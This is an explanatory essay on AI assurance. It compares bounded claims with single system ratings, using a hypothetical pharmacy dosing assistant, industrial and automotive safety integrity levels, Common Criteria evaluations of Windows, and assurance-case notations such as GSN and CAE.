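# Bounded claims and system ratings in AI assurance

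## Two ways to state how far an AI system can be trusted

AI assurance is the practice of using evidence and argument to give people justified confidence that an AI system has a stated property, such as safety, security, accuracy or fairness. The people who need this confidence usually had no part in developing the system. They include hospitals that want to buy it, insurers that have to price its risk, regulators and patients. Most of them cannot repeat the developer's tests, so they depend on someone else's verdict.

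A verdict on how far an AI system can be trusted can take two forms. A *system rating* is a single level, grade or mark for a whole system, or for the company behind it. A *bounded claim* is a statement about a system that can be true or false and that applies only to stated uses, conditions, configurations and periods. Both forms now appear in proposals for checking *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them.

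The choice between a bounded claim and a system rating matters more for general-purpose models than for most machines, because these models will answer questions on almost any subject, whether or not anyone has tested them on it. A user may not notice when a question falls outside what was tested. *Overgeneralised trust* means relying on a system in uses or conditions that the evidence did not cover.

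### One assistant, two verdicts

Imagine a hospital pharmacy with an assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model. Pharmacists type in a prescription; the assistant looks up the drug, does the arithmetic and replies that the dose is fine or that something is wrong with it. An outside assessor has examined the assistant and could report the result as a system rating:

> Level 3 of 4.

Or the assessor could report it as a bounded claim:

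> When pharmacists use this model version with these tools to check adult oral doses, harmful errors occur in at most 1 in 1,000 queries, with 95% confidence.

Anyone can read the rating, and a purchasing officer can use it to quickly rank six products. Its weakness is that one number covers everything the assistant does. A pharmacist about to ask about an infusion for a newborn has the same "Level 3" to go on as a colleague checking an adult's tablets.

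The claim takes longer to read than a level and covers fewer situations. It gives no information about children, injections, or nurses who use the assistant without a pharmacist. Within its limits, though, a pharmacy that sends 200 queries a day can calculate that it should plan for up to one harmful error every five days, on average, and decide whether a second human check is worth the time. The pharmacy can't do this calculation with a level unless the scale gives an error rate for it.

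Someone also has to decide whether a wrong answer counts as a "harmful error" if the pharmacist catches it, and whether a 17-year-old counts as an adult. The claim stops applying as soon as the developer switches to a new model version, even if the new version is better. "95% confidence" means roughly that if an assistant's error rate were above the stated limit, the assessor's test procedure would pass it at most one time in twenty.

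### Terms

The field's common vocabulary is in *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard from ISO, IEC and IEEE. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", with the note "By definition, assurance is about a claim." Under this definition, the sentence "the assistant has assurance" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a claim.

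The same standard defines a *claim* as a true-or-false statement that limits the values of a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about those values, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The pharmacy claim has most of these parts. The property is the rate of harmful errors, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the 95% expresses the uncertainty. The conditions are the pharmacists, the adult oral doses, the model version and the tools.

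The pharmacy claim has no time limit. Specifying the model version partly limits how long the claim applies, but the hospital could start stocking unfamiliar drugs while the version stays the same, so a careful assessor would probably add an expiry date. Similarly, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that conclusions from audits of AI companies can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors explicitly state the assumptions and conditions on which their findings depend, and that the findings lapse when those no longer hold.

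These limits make up the *scope* of a verdict: the uses, users, conditions, configuration and period to which it applies. *Evidence* is the data used in an argument to support a claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument has to explain why the data support the claim. For example, if an assessor ran 3,000 queries from last year's pharmacy log, somebody has to argue that next month's queries will be similar. Engineers set out this reasoning in a document called an assurance case, for which there are special notations.

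A *grade* is any mark on an ordered scale, such as a letter, a score, or a word like "strong" or "weak". A *level* is a grade whose requirements some authority has set in advance.

An *audit* is a systematic examination in which a qualified party checks an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims against evidence. In a *third-party audit*, the auditor is independent of the organisation. Within an audit, Brundage and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or an organisation. Their definition of frontier AI auditing includes both. An auditor could verify the pharmacy's 1-in-1,000 figure, or evaluate the assistant against a standard and assign it a level.

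### What the assessor judges and what the grade measures

Arguments about ratings and claims often confuse the object of a verdict with the quantity a grade measures. The object may be a whole system or a single claim. The grade can measure a property, such as how safe the assistant is, or the strength of the evidence. These two choices are independent, so four kinds of statement are possible.

| | The grade measures a property | The grade measures the strength of the evidence |
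|---|---|---|
| **Verdict on the whole system** | "The assistant is at Level 3 of 4 for safety." | "The assistant has had a Level 3 of 4 audit." |
| **Verdict on one claim** | "Harmful errors occur in at most 1 in 1,000 adult oral dose queries." | "That limit holds with 95% confidence." |

A bare "Level 3 of 4" could belong in either cell of the top row, and a buyer who guesses wrong may choose the worse product. Suppose the scale measures the strength of the evidence, and assistant A has Level 3 while assistant B has Level 2. A long, careful trial may have established almost beyond doubt that A makes a harmful error once in 200 queries. B may make one only once in 2,000 queries but have the lower level because its trial was short.

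Real scales can be misread in this way. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose express how confident a sceptical outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. Auditors at the higher levels rely less on the company's word, and at the top level they can rule out significant deception by the company. They could also conclude, with very great confidence, that the company's safeguards do not work, so the top level does not mean "very safe".

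Older engineering usage is not much clearer. ISO/IEC/IEEE define an *integrity level*, a term from safety engineering, as the degree of confidence that a system meets an associated claim about reducing risk. They note that this differs from the likelihood that the system meets the claim, although the two are "closely related". They also note that the relevant communities have not agreed on a definition of "integrity" that fits the phrase.

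Bounded claims only partly avoid this problem. A longer trial can raise the pharmacy's confidence from 95% to 99% without making the assistant any less dangerous. The same test results also support a looser error limit with more confidence, or a tighter limit with less, so neither number means much alone. But a reader of the claim sees both numbers and can tell which is the error limit and which is the confidence level.

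### Trust that outruns the evidence

Researchers were studying misplaced trust in machines long before language models. In *Trust in automation*, a review of that work, Lee and See (2004) describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits.

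Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. A pharmacist may trust the assistant and still not consult it on a busy afternoon. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine.

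*Calibration* is how well a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. People who trust it beyond its capability (overtrust) can end up misusing it, and those who trust it too little (distrust) can end up giving up a useful tool.

*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the assistant is excellent with some drugs and poor with others, but the pharmacist trusts it almost as much with the second group as with the first, resolution is low.

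*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts individual functions and modes to different degrees, and low when their trust reflects the capabilities of the entire system. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in time and circumstances. A pharmacist with high temporal specificity would trust the assistant less while its link to the drug database is down.

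Overgeneralised trust is mainly a failure of specificity, and it can go unnoticed when calibration looks good on average. Suppose the assistant makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 queries about adult oral doses and 1 of 50 about children's doses, and children's doses make up 5% of all queries. The overall error rate is about 1 in 500. A pharmacist whose trust matches that rate is right about the system as a whole, but she expects twice as many errors as occur in adult queries and only a tenth as many as occur in children's queries.

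Lee and See compare trust with the automation's true capability, but an assessor never observes that directly and has only evidence. To use these terms in assurance, we therefore have to compare trust with the evidence instead. The assistant might in fact be excellent with children's doses, in which case a pharmacist who relied on it there would not be overtrusting it in Lee and See's sense. She would still be trusting it beyond the evidence, and it would be luck that her trust matched its capability.

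This analysis seems to favour bounded claims, but Lee and See's review also gives a reason for doubt. A single level for the whole assistant gives a pharmacist no way to trust one function more than another, and Lee and See suggest that high functional specificity may require specific information at each level of detail. However, they also say that people fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to understand completely, and a user without time to understand the assistant may not have time to read forty claims about it either. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, and a rating provides a similar shortcut.

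Auditors in other fields face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term *expectations gap* for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower task auditors perform. Careful wording in audit reports has evidently not been enough to close the gap.

### How claims entered AI policy

Official definitions of assurance did not always centre on claims. The glossary entry for *security assurance* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists both older and newer definitions. Older guidance defines assurance as confidence that the security controls in an information system are effective. A more recent assessment guide defines it as justified confidence that a security or privacy claim "has been or will be achieved", which is the wording of the international standard.

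*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, made an early and detailed case for claims in AI policy. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether any of them followed their own. The report proposed *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. "Verifiable" has a looser meaning here than in formal verification, which aims for mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues expected that most claims about AI could be established only to some degree of likelihood.

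They feared that if outsiders could not check developers' claims, people would swing between blind trust and blind rejection. They wanted confidence to be in proportion to the evidence, which is close to what Lee and See mean by calibration. They looked to the assurance cases of the nuclear and aviation industries for methods. Their first recommendation was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

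A verifiable claim may still be unbounded. The sample claims in the 2020 report range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests. Another is that the cloud services running a company's AI systems are secure, with no mention of which attackers, which configuration or what period. Most concern a developer's conduct, whereas the pharmacy claim concerns a system's performance. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

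Four years later the idea appeared in a US government report on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. One part of the report, *AI System Evaluations* (2024), sets a minimum standard for audits, which should be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations and about the controls that govern it. Including limitations matters because a developer who has to state them has begun to write a scope. The agency recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems, where regulators have the authority. It also recorded commenters' warnings that audits can turn into checklists or "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

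*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, part of a 2024 NTIA report, places the burden on those who release AI systems to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and to keep proving it throughout the systems' lives. But the title pairs claims with trustworthiness, and the text moves from one to the other. It presents certification as one possible form of proof. An independent body certifies that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. Such a certificate is a verdict on the system, and its holder need not publish any claim with an error rate. NTIA thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market. It considered mandatory certification of every AI system impractical, and noted the concern that licensing would favour established companies.

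Both vocabularies are still in use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a way to demonstrate that AI systems are trustworthy, so the verdict is about the system. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six AI companies have agreed, under a White House accord, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could write their conclusions in either vocabulary.

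## What safety and security levels measure

Engineers assigned levels to safety equipment and software long before anyone proposed them for frontier AI. Three established scales cover industrial safety equipment, cars and the security of IT products. None of them measures how safe or secure a whole system is, although all three look like simple grades.

### Safety integrity levels

A chemical plant has ordinary controls that keep it running and separate safety equipment for when those controls fail. For example, if the pressure in a tank rises too far, a sensor detects it, a controller processes the signal and a valve shuts off the inflow. Together they perform one *safety function*. IEC 61508, an international standard first published in 1998, covers safety functions that depend on electronics or software. Engineers who follow it assign each function one of four *safety integrity levels*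 (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4.

Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on the standard, gives one set of ranges for functions that have to act less than once a year, and another for functions that act more often or run all the time:

| Level | Average probability of failure per demand (less than one demand a year) | Average dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands or continuous use) |
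|---|---|---|
| **SIL 4** | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| **SIL 3** | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| **SIL 2** | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| **SIL 1** | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A pressure shutdown that fails on 1 demand in 200 has a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the range for SIL 2. In a tank where the pressure rises too far once every two years, the shutdown would fail to stop it about once in 400 years. In a second tank, where the pressure rises too far once every 20 years, the same shutdown would fail to stop it about once in 4,000 years. Both tanks have a SIL 2 shutdown, but the accident is ten times as likely in the first.

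Lundteigen stresses that a SIL always belongs to a specific safety function, not to the safety system as a whole. One plant might have a SIL 2 function against high pressure, a SIL 1 function against gas leaks and no function to stop a tank from overflowing, so calling it "a SIL 2 plant" would have no defined meaning.

Certification companies do issue "SIL certificates" for individual products, but according to Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a help page from a maker of industrial equipment, a SIL 2 rating for a valve means only that the valve can support safety functions up to SIL 2. A buyer could easily conclude that the valve provides SIL 2 safety by itself. Even a shutdown made entirely of SIL 2 parts can fall short of SIL 2. Suppose the sensor fails on 0.4% of demands, the controller on 0.1% and the valve on 0.8%. Each part is within the SIL 2 range,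 but the shutdown needs all three to work, so it fails on about 1.3% of demands and reaches only SIL 1.

According to Lundteigen, engineers use levels instead of simply stating a probability because the calculated probability leaves out some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data and assumptions. It often misses *systematic faults*, such as a programming mistake in every copy of a controller. Each level therefore also sets requirements for hardware, software development, procedures and tools, which become stricter as the level rises. The evidence for a SIL 3 function is partly failure data and partly proof that people worked in the required way. Good working methods are much less direct evidence of rare failures than failure data is, but for software they may be the best evidence anyone can offer.

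After installation, plant owners record failures, recalculate the probabilities and, if a function falls short of its level, test it more often or replace equipment.

### Automotive safety integrity levels

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Its four *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level by considering what would happen if a function went wrong in a particular driving situation. They score three things:

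- **Severity:** how bad the injuries could be, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- **Exposure:** how often the car is in that situation, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (often).
- **Controllability:** how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, from C1 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

The standard combines the scores with a lookup table, but adding them gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

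Suppose a fault in the electric steering turns the wheel without the driver's input. On a motorway, engineers might score this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. At walking pace in a car park, they might score it S1, E4 and C1, which needs no ASIL. The steering has to meet the stricter result.

An ASIL measures how much care a function needs, given the danger if it fails. A car with ten ASIL D functions may just have more functions whose failure could kill someone than a car with five, so the higher count doesn't make it safer.

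The level also depends on an assumption about a person. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that ISO 26262 treats the driver as part of the safety mechanism, which is why controllability is one of the scores. If the car were parking itself while the driver watched a film, the engineers might have to change C1 to C3, and the car-park fault would go from no ASIL to ASIL B with no change to the steering. (Driving automation levels are a different scale, which describes how a person and a car share the driving.)

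### Common Criteria levels

The Common Criteria are an international set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products. Each evaluation checks a product against a *security target*, a document that specifies the product's version and configuration, the threats it should resist, the security functions it should have and the environment it needs. A security target can adopt a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls.

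After the evaluation, the product receives an *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7, which shows how thorough the evaluation was. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) describes EAL1 as a test of whether the product's functions work correctly. By EAL4, evaluators also review the design and search independently for vulnerabilities. EAL7 requires formal verification, which checks the design mathematically.

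An EAL number means little without the requirements the product was evaluated against. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the security researcher Jonathan Shapiro gives the example of a buyer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could correctly get an EAL4 rating for a program that very reliably paints the screen red, but that program would be useless to the buyer.

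An EAL grades the strength of the evidence, but people easily mistake it for a grade of security. Redmond Channel Partner's article warns at length that a certificate does not make Windows secure, but then recommends the scale for "the relative level of security each evaluation level defines".

### A level as shorthand for a bounded claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-3, part of the international standard on assurance, sets rules for creating scales like these. The current (2023) edition uses the definition of an integrity level already given, confidence in a claim about reducing risk. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the claim for IEC 61508 is that a safety system satisfactorily performs the specified safety functions under all the stated conditions.

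An earlier edition, which IEEE (2013) adopted, tied the two even more closely by defining the integrity level as the claim itself, including its scope, an allowable uncertainty and limits on a property's values. The letter or number was only a label for the claim. Whoever defined a level also had to list requirements for achieving it and justify why meeting them would show that the claim was true.

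The standard includes an invented example about cash machines. Each machine gets one label for availability and another for reliability:

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| **a** | Mean time to repair is one day or less |
| **b** | Mean time to repair is one hour or less |
| **c** | Mean time to repair is 10 minutes or less |
| **A** | Mean time between failures is one month or more |
| **B** | Mean time between failures is six months or more |
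| **C** | Mean time between failures is one year or more |

The claims cover only the software inside the machine, not its hardware or the bank's central server, and each must hold with a probability of 90%. A machine in a shopping centre might need levels a and B, while one for a bank's major customers, who would be angrier about a long wait, might need c and C.

A level can be a short way to write a bounded claim. Anyone who knows the scheme can expand "level c" into a sentence with a property, a limit, a scope and an uncertainty. "Level 3 of 4" for the pharmacy assistant would be much more useful if the scale's owner had published a sentence like this for Level 3.

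The cash-machine example also shows how the shorthand can fail. To reach level a, a developer must show that failures are traceable, using a tested logging function. Good logs would help a technician, but the technician could still take a week to arrive. The IEEE standard requires a justification for the step from logs to repair times, but omits it from the example for brevity. Without that justification, a developer can meet the requirement even if the claim is false.

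In the example, security levels I, II and III require only EAL1, EAL4 and EAL7, with no security target or protection profile. These "claims" specify how thoroughly somebody should check the machine but not what they should check it for, so Shapiro's red-screen program could satisfy them.

### Windows NT 3.5 and the C2 rating

Before the Common Criteria, the US government rated operating systems under criteria nicknamed "the Orange Book". According to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), a C2 system had to identify its users, let them control access to their data, keep an audit record and stop one user from recovering data that another had deleted. In the summer of 1995, the National Security Agency (NSA) gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating.

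NT's C2 security rating applied to a much more limited machine than most people would have had on their desks. Webster (1999), in *NT scales C2 security heights*, quotes a report in The Register that the rating required administrators to disable networking and the floppy drive and to make the standard file permissions very restrictive.

The floppy drive mattered because someone could start the computer from it without starting Windows, and then read, copy or delete protected files. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) describes a consultant who did this in front of dozens of people at a conference. The NSA told reporters that no operating system could receive a C2 rating if the system and its hardware allowed this. The head of Microsoft's certification team explained that the two Compaq computers in the evaluation had disabled floppy drives.

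Microsoft's advertising was less specific. Its support article *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* offered "C2 secure versions" for sale and suggested that any organisation with sensitive business data might need these features. The article tells customers to buy an administrator's guide as a first step towards a secure installation, but it does not mention networking. The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that Microsoft described both NT Workstation and NT Server as fully meeting C2, while the company's own configuration tool showed that they did so only with every network component switched off, a significant restriction for a server product.

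At least one large customer seems to have relied on the rating well beyond its scope. The US Defense Information Systems Agency planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a 6,500-node network. A study commissioned by the agency concluded that the floppy-drive weakness left NT unable to provide the required C2 security features. The agency's chief information officer told reporters that she had not known about this conclusion and had approved the installations. She said that she looked to the NSA for authority, and "they have just certified Windows NT as a C2 system."

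This is a clear case of overgeneralised trust, because the agency used the NSA's evaluation of stand-alone machines to justify a network. However, the evidence is only one official's answer to a reporter, and the agency may have had other protections in place.

In December 1999, Windows NT 4.0 also received a C2 rating, for both networked and stand-alone computers. A buyer comparing ratings would have seen "C2" for both versions, although only the newer one had passed on a network. The title of Microsoft's 1999 press release about a roughly equivalent British rating, *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0*, also mentioned no limits. Microsoft's technical pages did state limits, but these were not part of the rating that people repeated. For example, *C2 Evaluation* explains that a rating indicates the security a product can provide "when properly configured and used".

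### Windows 2000 and EAL4

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, which Microsoft "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner. The certificate covered three editions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on particular Compaq and Dell computers. Unlike the NT 3.5 rating, it covered networked computers, but the security target assumed that the whole network was under the same administrative control. The evaluators did not examine e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions or Terminal Services, which lets people use a computer remotely.

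The security target followed a protection profile from the NSA. As Shapiro quotes it, the profile was for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It was not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro's translation for ordinary users began, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail".

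Shapiro thought the profile's requirements were too weak to make a system secure, and that EAL4 was a weak test of whether a product met them. He compared an EAL4 evaluation to a financial audit in which the auditor checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. In his view, the certificate gave buyers good reason to believe that Windows 2000 met the profile's requirements, but those requirements were inadequate.

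The first criticism is stronger because the profile itself supports it. In the second, Shapiro goes too far when he claims that an EAL4 rating gives no information about the quality of the software, since Redmond Channel Partner's description of the level includes testing and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Shapiro was also working on a rival operating system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, so Microsoft had not chosen an easier profile over a harder one.

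In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) agreed with Shapiro's general idea but complained that people often overstate what an EAL means for a product's security. He also pointed out that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their supporters probably expected. This makes levels even harder to compare, because if two vendors each write their own security target, their EAL4 certificates may have few requirements in common.

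It is unclear how many buyers misread the rating. The evidence here is one expert's impressions from a mailing-list discussion. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) agreed with another participant that businesses considered EAL4 systems good enough to deploy, and argued that routine break-ins proved those businesses wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, Shapiro blamed a form of "grade inflation", in which people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were because they feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

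Windows 2000 is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that publishing bounded claims is enough to prevent misplaced trust, because it had both kinds of verdict. The security target set out the product's limits over 121 pages. But "EAL4" was what fitted in a headline. Shapiro suggested writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials in front, which at least shows readers that there is something to look up. A short claim could have done more:

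> When set up as specified, Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 protects against casual misuse by non-hostile users on a network under one administration.

This leaves out a lot, including which services are excluded and how thoroughly anyone checked the claim. But it is short enough for an advertisement, and a buyer who wanted to put a server on the internet would know to ask more questions.

### The case for levels

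Shapiro himself says buyers need something like the Common Criteria because most can't work out their own security requirements, and a vendor is unlikely to let them inspect its code. With a protection profile, experts write the requirements once and an independent team checks products against them. If two products meet the same suitable profile, the one with the higher EAL is the better choice, and the buyer can see this without reading either security target.

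Levels are also easy to require. ISO/IEC/IEEE list agreements between suppliers and buyers as one important use of levels. Some government offices would buy only products with Common Criteria certificates, and Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+* reports that 26 nations recognised the scheme. A regulator can write "SIL 2" into a permit, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. If every supplier worded its own claims, the regulator and the insurer would have to judge each wording and decide whether one supplier's "harmful error" meant the same as another's.

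A good scale also saves work, because the people who define a level argue only once that its requirements are enough to support its claim, and many projects can then reuse the argument. IEEE compares a level to a pre-packaged, reusable assurance case. Reusing an argument can be better than letting each developer write a new one, especially if the developer is small or has a strong interest in the conclusion.

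The best argument for levels is that they limit a supplier's freedom to choose flattering claims. If the developer of the pharmacy assistant could pick its own claims, it might truthfully publish an excellent error rate for adult tablets and never mention children's doses. A fixed scale can require a result for both. Likewise, Microsoft could not get a C2 rating for good passwords and access controls alone, because C2 also required an audit record.

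A fixed list of requirements doesn't prevent a supplier from choosing what to submit for testing. Microsoft said in *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* that it had left some components out of the evaluation to save the NSA time, not because they would fail. This may well be true, but a buyer who saw only the rating would not have known that anything was missing. To prevent this, someone other than the supplier has to set the scope as well as the requirements.

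IEC 61508 comes closer to doing this. A risk analysis of the plant determines which safety functions it needs and at what level, before anyone chooses products. If the plant needs a SIL 3 pressure shutdown, a supplier can't meet that requirement with a gas detector, however good.

Safety and security levels depend on the people who write the scale knowing which requirements lead to safe or secure systems. ISO/IEC/IEEE therefore allow integrity levels only in areas where there is substantial relevant experience and those people understand it well. When the risks are new or poorly understood, IEEE recommend an assurance case instead.

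Gaining that experience can take a long time. Lundteigen describes how engineers in the 1980s doubted whether they could use programmable controllers for safety. Software was harder to inspect than wired relays, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and engineers had no widely accepted way to develop it for safety-critical uses. IEC 61508 did not appear until 1998. AI companies' own safety levels and the proposed AI Assurance Levels have had much less time to build a comparable record, and AI systems change far faster than pressure valves do.

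## How a claim with stated limits is argued

When no established scale fits a system, its developers have to argue for each claim themselves. They do this in an assurance case, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as an auditable record giving "a convincing and sound argument for a claim" based on tangible evidence and in a given context. The best-known kind is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and lists car-making, healthcare and high-rise building safety among the fields that have since adopted it.

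Most modern assurance cases borrow from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into six parts. *The Toulmin pattern*, a page from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, briefly defines all six, and the pharmacy assistant can illustrate them. The *data* are that the assistant answered 3,000 test queries without a harmful error. The *claim* is that it will rarely make one next month. The *warrant* is the rule that connects the data to the claim, here that a large random sample resembles the whole. The *backing* for the warrant is statistical theory. The *qualifier*, "with 95% confidence", expresses how strongly the data support the claim. A *rebuttal* describes circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as the hospital stocking unfamiliar drugs.

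### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York drew on Toulmin's work when they created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives traffic management and nuclear power as examples of the industries they had in mind. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an association of engineers. A GSN argument is a diagram with six main elements:

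- **Goal** (rectangle): a claim, written as a full sentence.
- **Strategy** (parallelogram): a description of how smaller goals support a larger one.
- **Solution** (circle): a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- **Context** (rounded rectangle): a definition, document or statement that fixes what a goal or strategy refers to.
- **Assumption** (oval marked A): a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
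- **Justification** (oval marked J): the reason why the author thinks a goal or strategy is appropriate.

Solid-headed arrows connect a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows connect goals and strategies to their context, assumptions and justifications.

GSN records scope mainly in context elements. According to SCSC, a context limits the scope of the goal it is attached to and applies to the whole argument underneath, so the author doesn't need to repeat it. Assumptions carry down in the same way, but a justification applies only to the element beside it. Assumptions can also show where the author's responsibility ends. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, suggests using them where another party must settle the scope of a claim. For example, the assessor might assume that the hospital keeps its drug database up to date.

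Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, published a six-step method for building these diagrams in 1998. The person building the diagram first states a goal, then its basis, including its context, and then a strategy and the basis for that strategy. They then either break the goal into smaller goals and repeat the process for each, or point to evidence that supports it directly. Anyone who follows this order has to write down the limits of a claim before choosing the evidence.

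### Claims, arguments, evidence

Adelard developed a simpler notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, explains its three elements. Claims and evidence have much the same meanings as in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary. An argument is the rule that links evidence, or a set of smaller claims, to the larger claim they support.

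CAE in this basic form has no separate shape for context or assumptions, so an author has to write the limits into the claim itself. In GSN, the top goal could be "Harmful errors occur in at most 1 in 1,000 queries, with 95% confidence", with the users, doses, model version and tools in boxes beside it. In CAE, the top claim would be the full sentence about pharmacists checking adult oral doses.

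A GSN goal is short and easy to read, but someone can copy it into a brochure without the side boxes that state its limits, much as people repeated the "C2" rating without mentioning the disabled floppy drive. A CAE claim keeps its limits when quoted, but it is long, and an author who tires of repeating the limits may omit them from the smaller claims below it.

### The pharmacy claim as an argument

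Here is a GSN argument for the pharmacy claim, written out as eight statements:

| Label | Element | Statement | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1** | Goal | Harmful errors occur in at most 1 in 1,000 queries, with 95% confidence. | (top of the argument) |
| **C1** | Context | "Queries" are pharmacists' checks of oral doses for patients aged 18 or over. | G1 |
| **C2** | Context | The assistant runs model version 7 with the hospital's drug database. | G1 |
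| **S1** | Strategy | Estimate of the error rate from a random sample of past queries | G1 |
| **A1** | Assumption | Next month's queries will resemble last year's. | S1 |
| **J1** | Justification | If the error rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of samples of 3,000 would contain no harmful errors. | S1 |
| **G2** | Goal | The assistant made no harmful errors on 3,000 random queries from last year's log. | S1 |
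| **Sn1** | Solution | Record of all 3,000 answers, each marked by two pharmacists | G2 |

The marked answers, at the bottom of the argument, show that G2 is true. The calculation in J1 shows why a clean sample of that size supports a limit of 1 in 1,000, and A1 extends the result from last year to next month. C1 and C2 apply to the whole argument.

If C1 were deleted, the other seven statements could keep the same wording, and a reader who had never seen C1 could not tell that anything was missing. But G1 would then cover every query anyone types in, including a nurse's question about an infusion for a newborn. G2 would also imply that the assessor sampled the whole log, when the sample contained only pharmacists' checks of adult oral doses.

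If the assistant makes harmful errors in 1 of 50 queries about children's doses, as in the earlier example, the overall error rate is about 1 in 500, twice the limit in G1. The conclusion is then false, even though the assessor's test was sound, the record is accurate and the arithmetic in J1 is right.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) states that an argument's validity depends on its context, and that the validity of the conclusion is undefined if the author gives no justification for a strategy. Without J1, a reader could not tell whether 3,000 queries were enough.

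Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE rules for assurance cases, each item of evidence also has its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions. The record in Sn1 would therefore need a note that it covers adult oral doses, and an attentive reviewer could tell from that note that G1 had lost its context. According to the standard, the limitations of an assurance case also appear in training, user guidance and operators' aids. This matters in the pharmacy because a pharmacist is far more likely to see a warning on the screen than a context box in an assessor's diagram.

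### Claims that hold only within limits

Lee and colleagues review 112 studies of AI safety cases and related arguments, and sort the claims by how each one qualifies safety. An *absolute* claim is that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose. A *marginal* claim is that it is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version. *Capability-limited* claims rest on what the system cannot do, for example because it has no internet connection. Two other types include operating limits in the claim.

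A *constrained* claim holds only under stated conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. This example specifies the users and the data, but not what "safe" rules out. The pharmacy claim is also constrained, but it is more exact because it replaces "safe" with an error rate.

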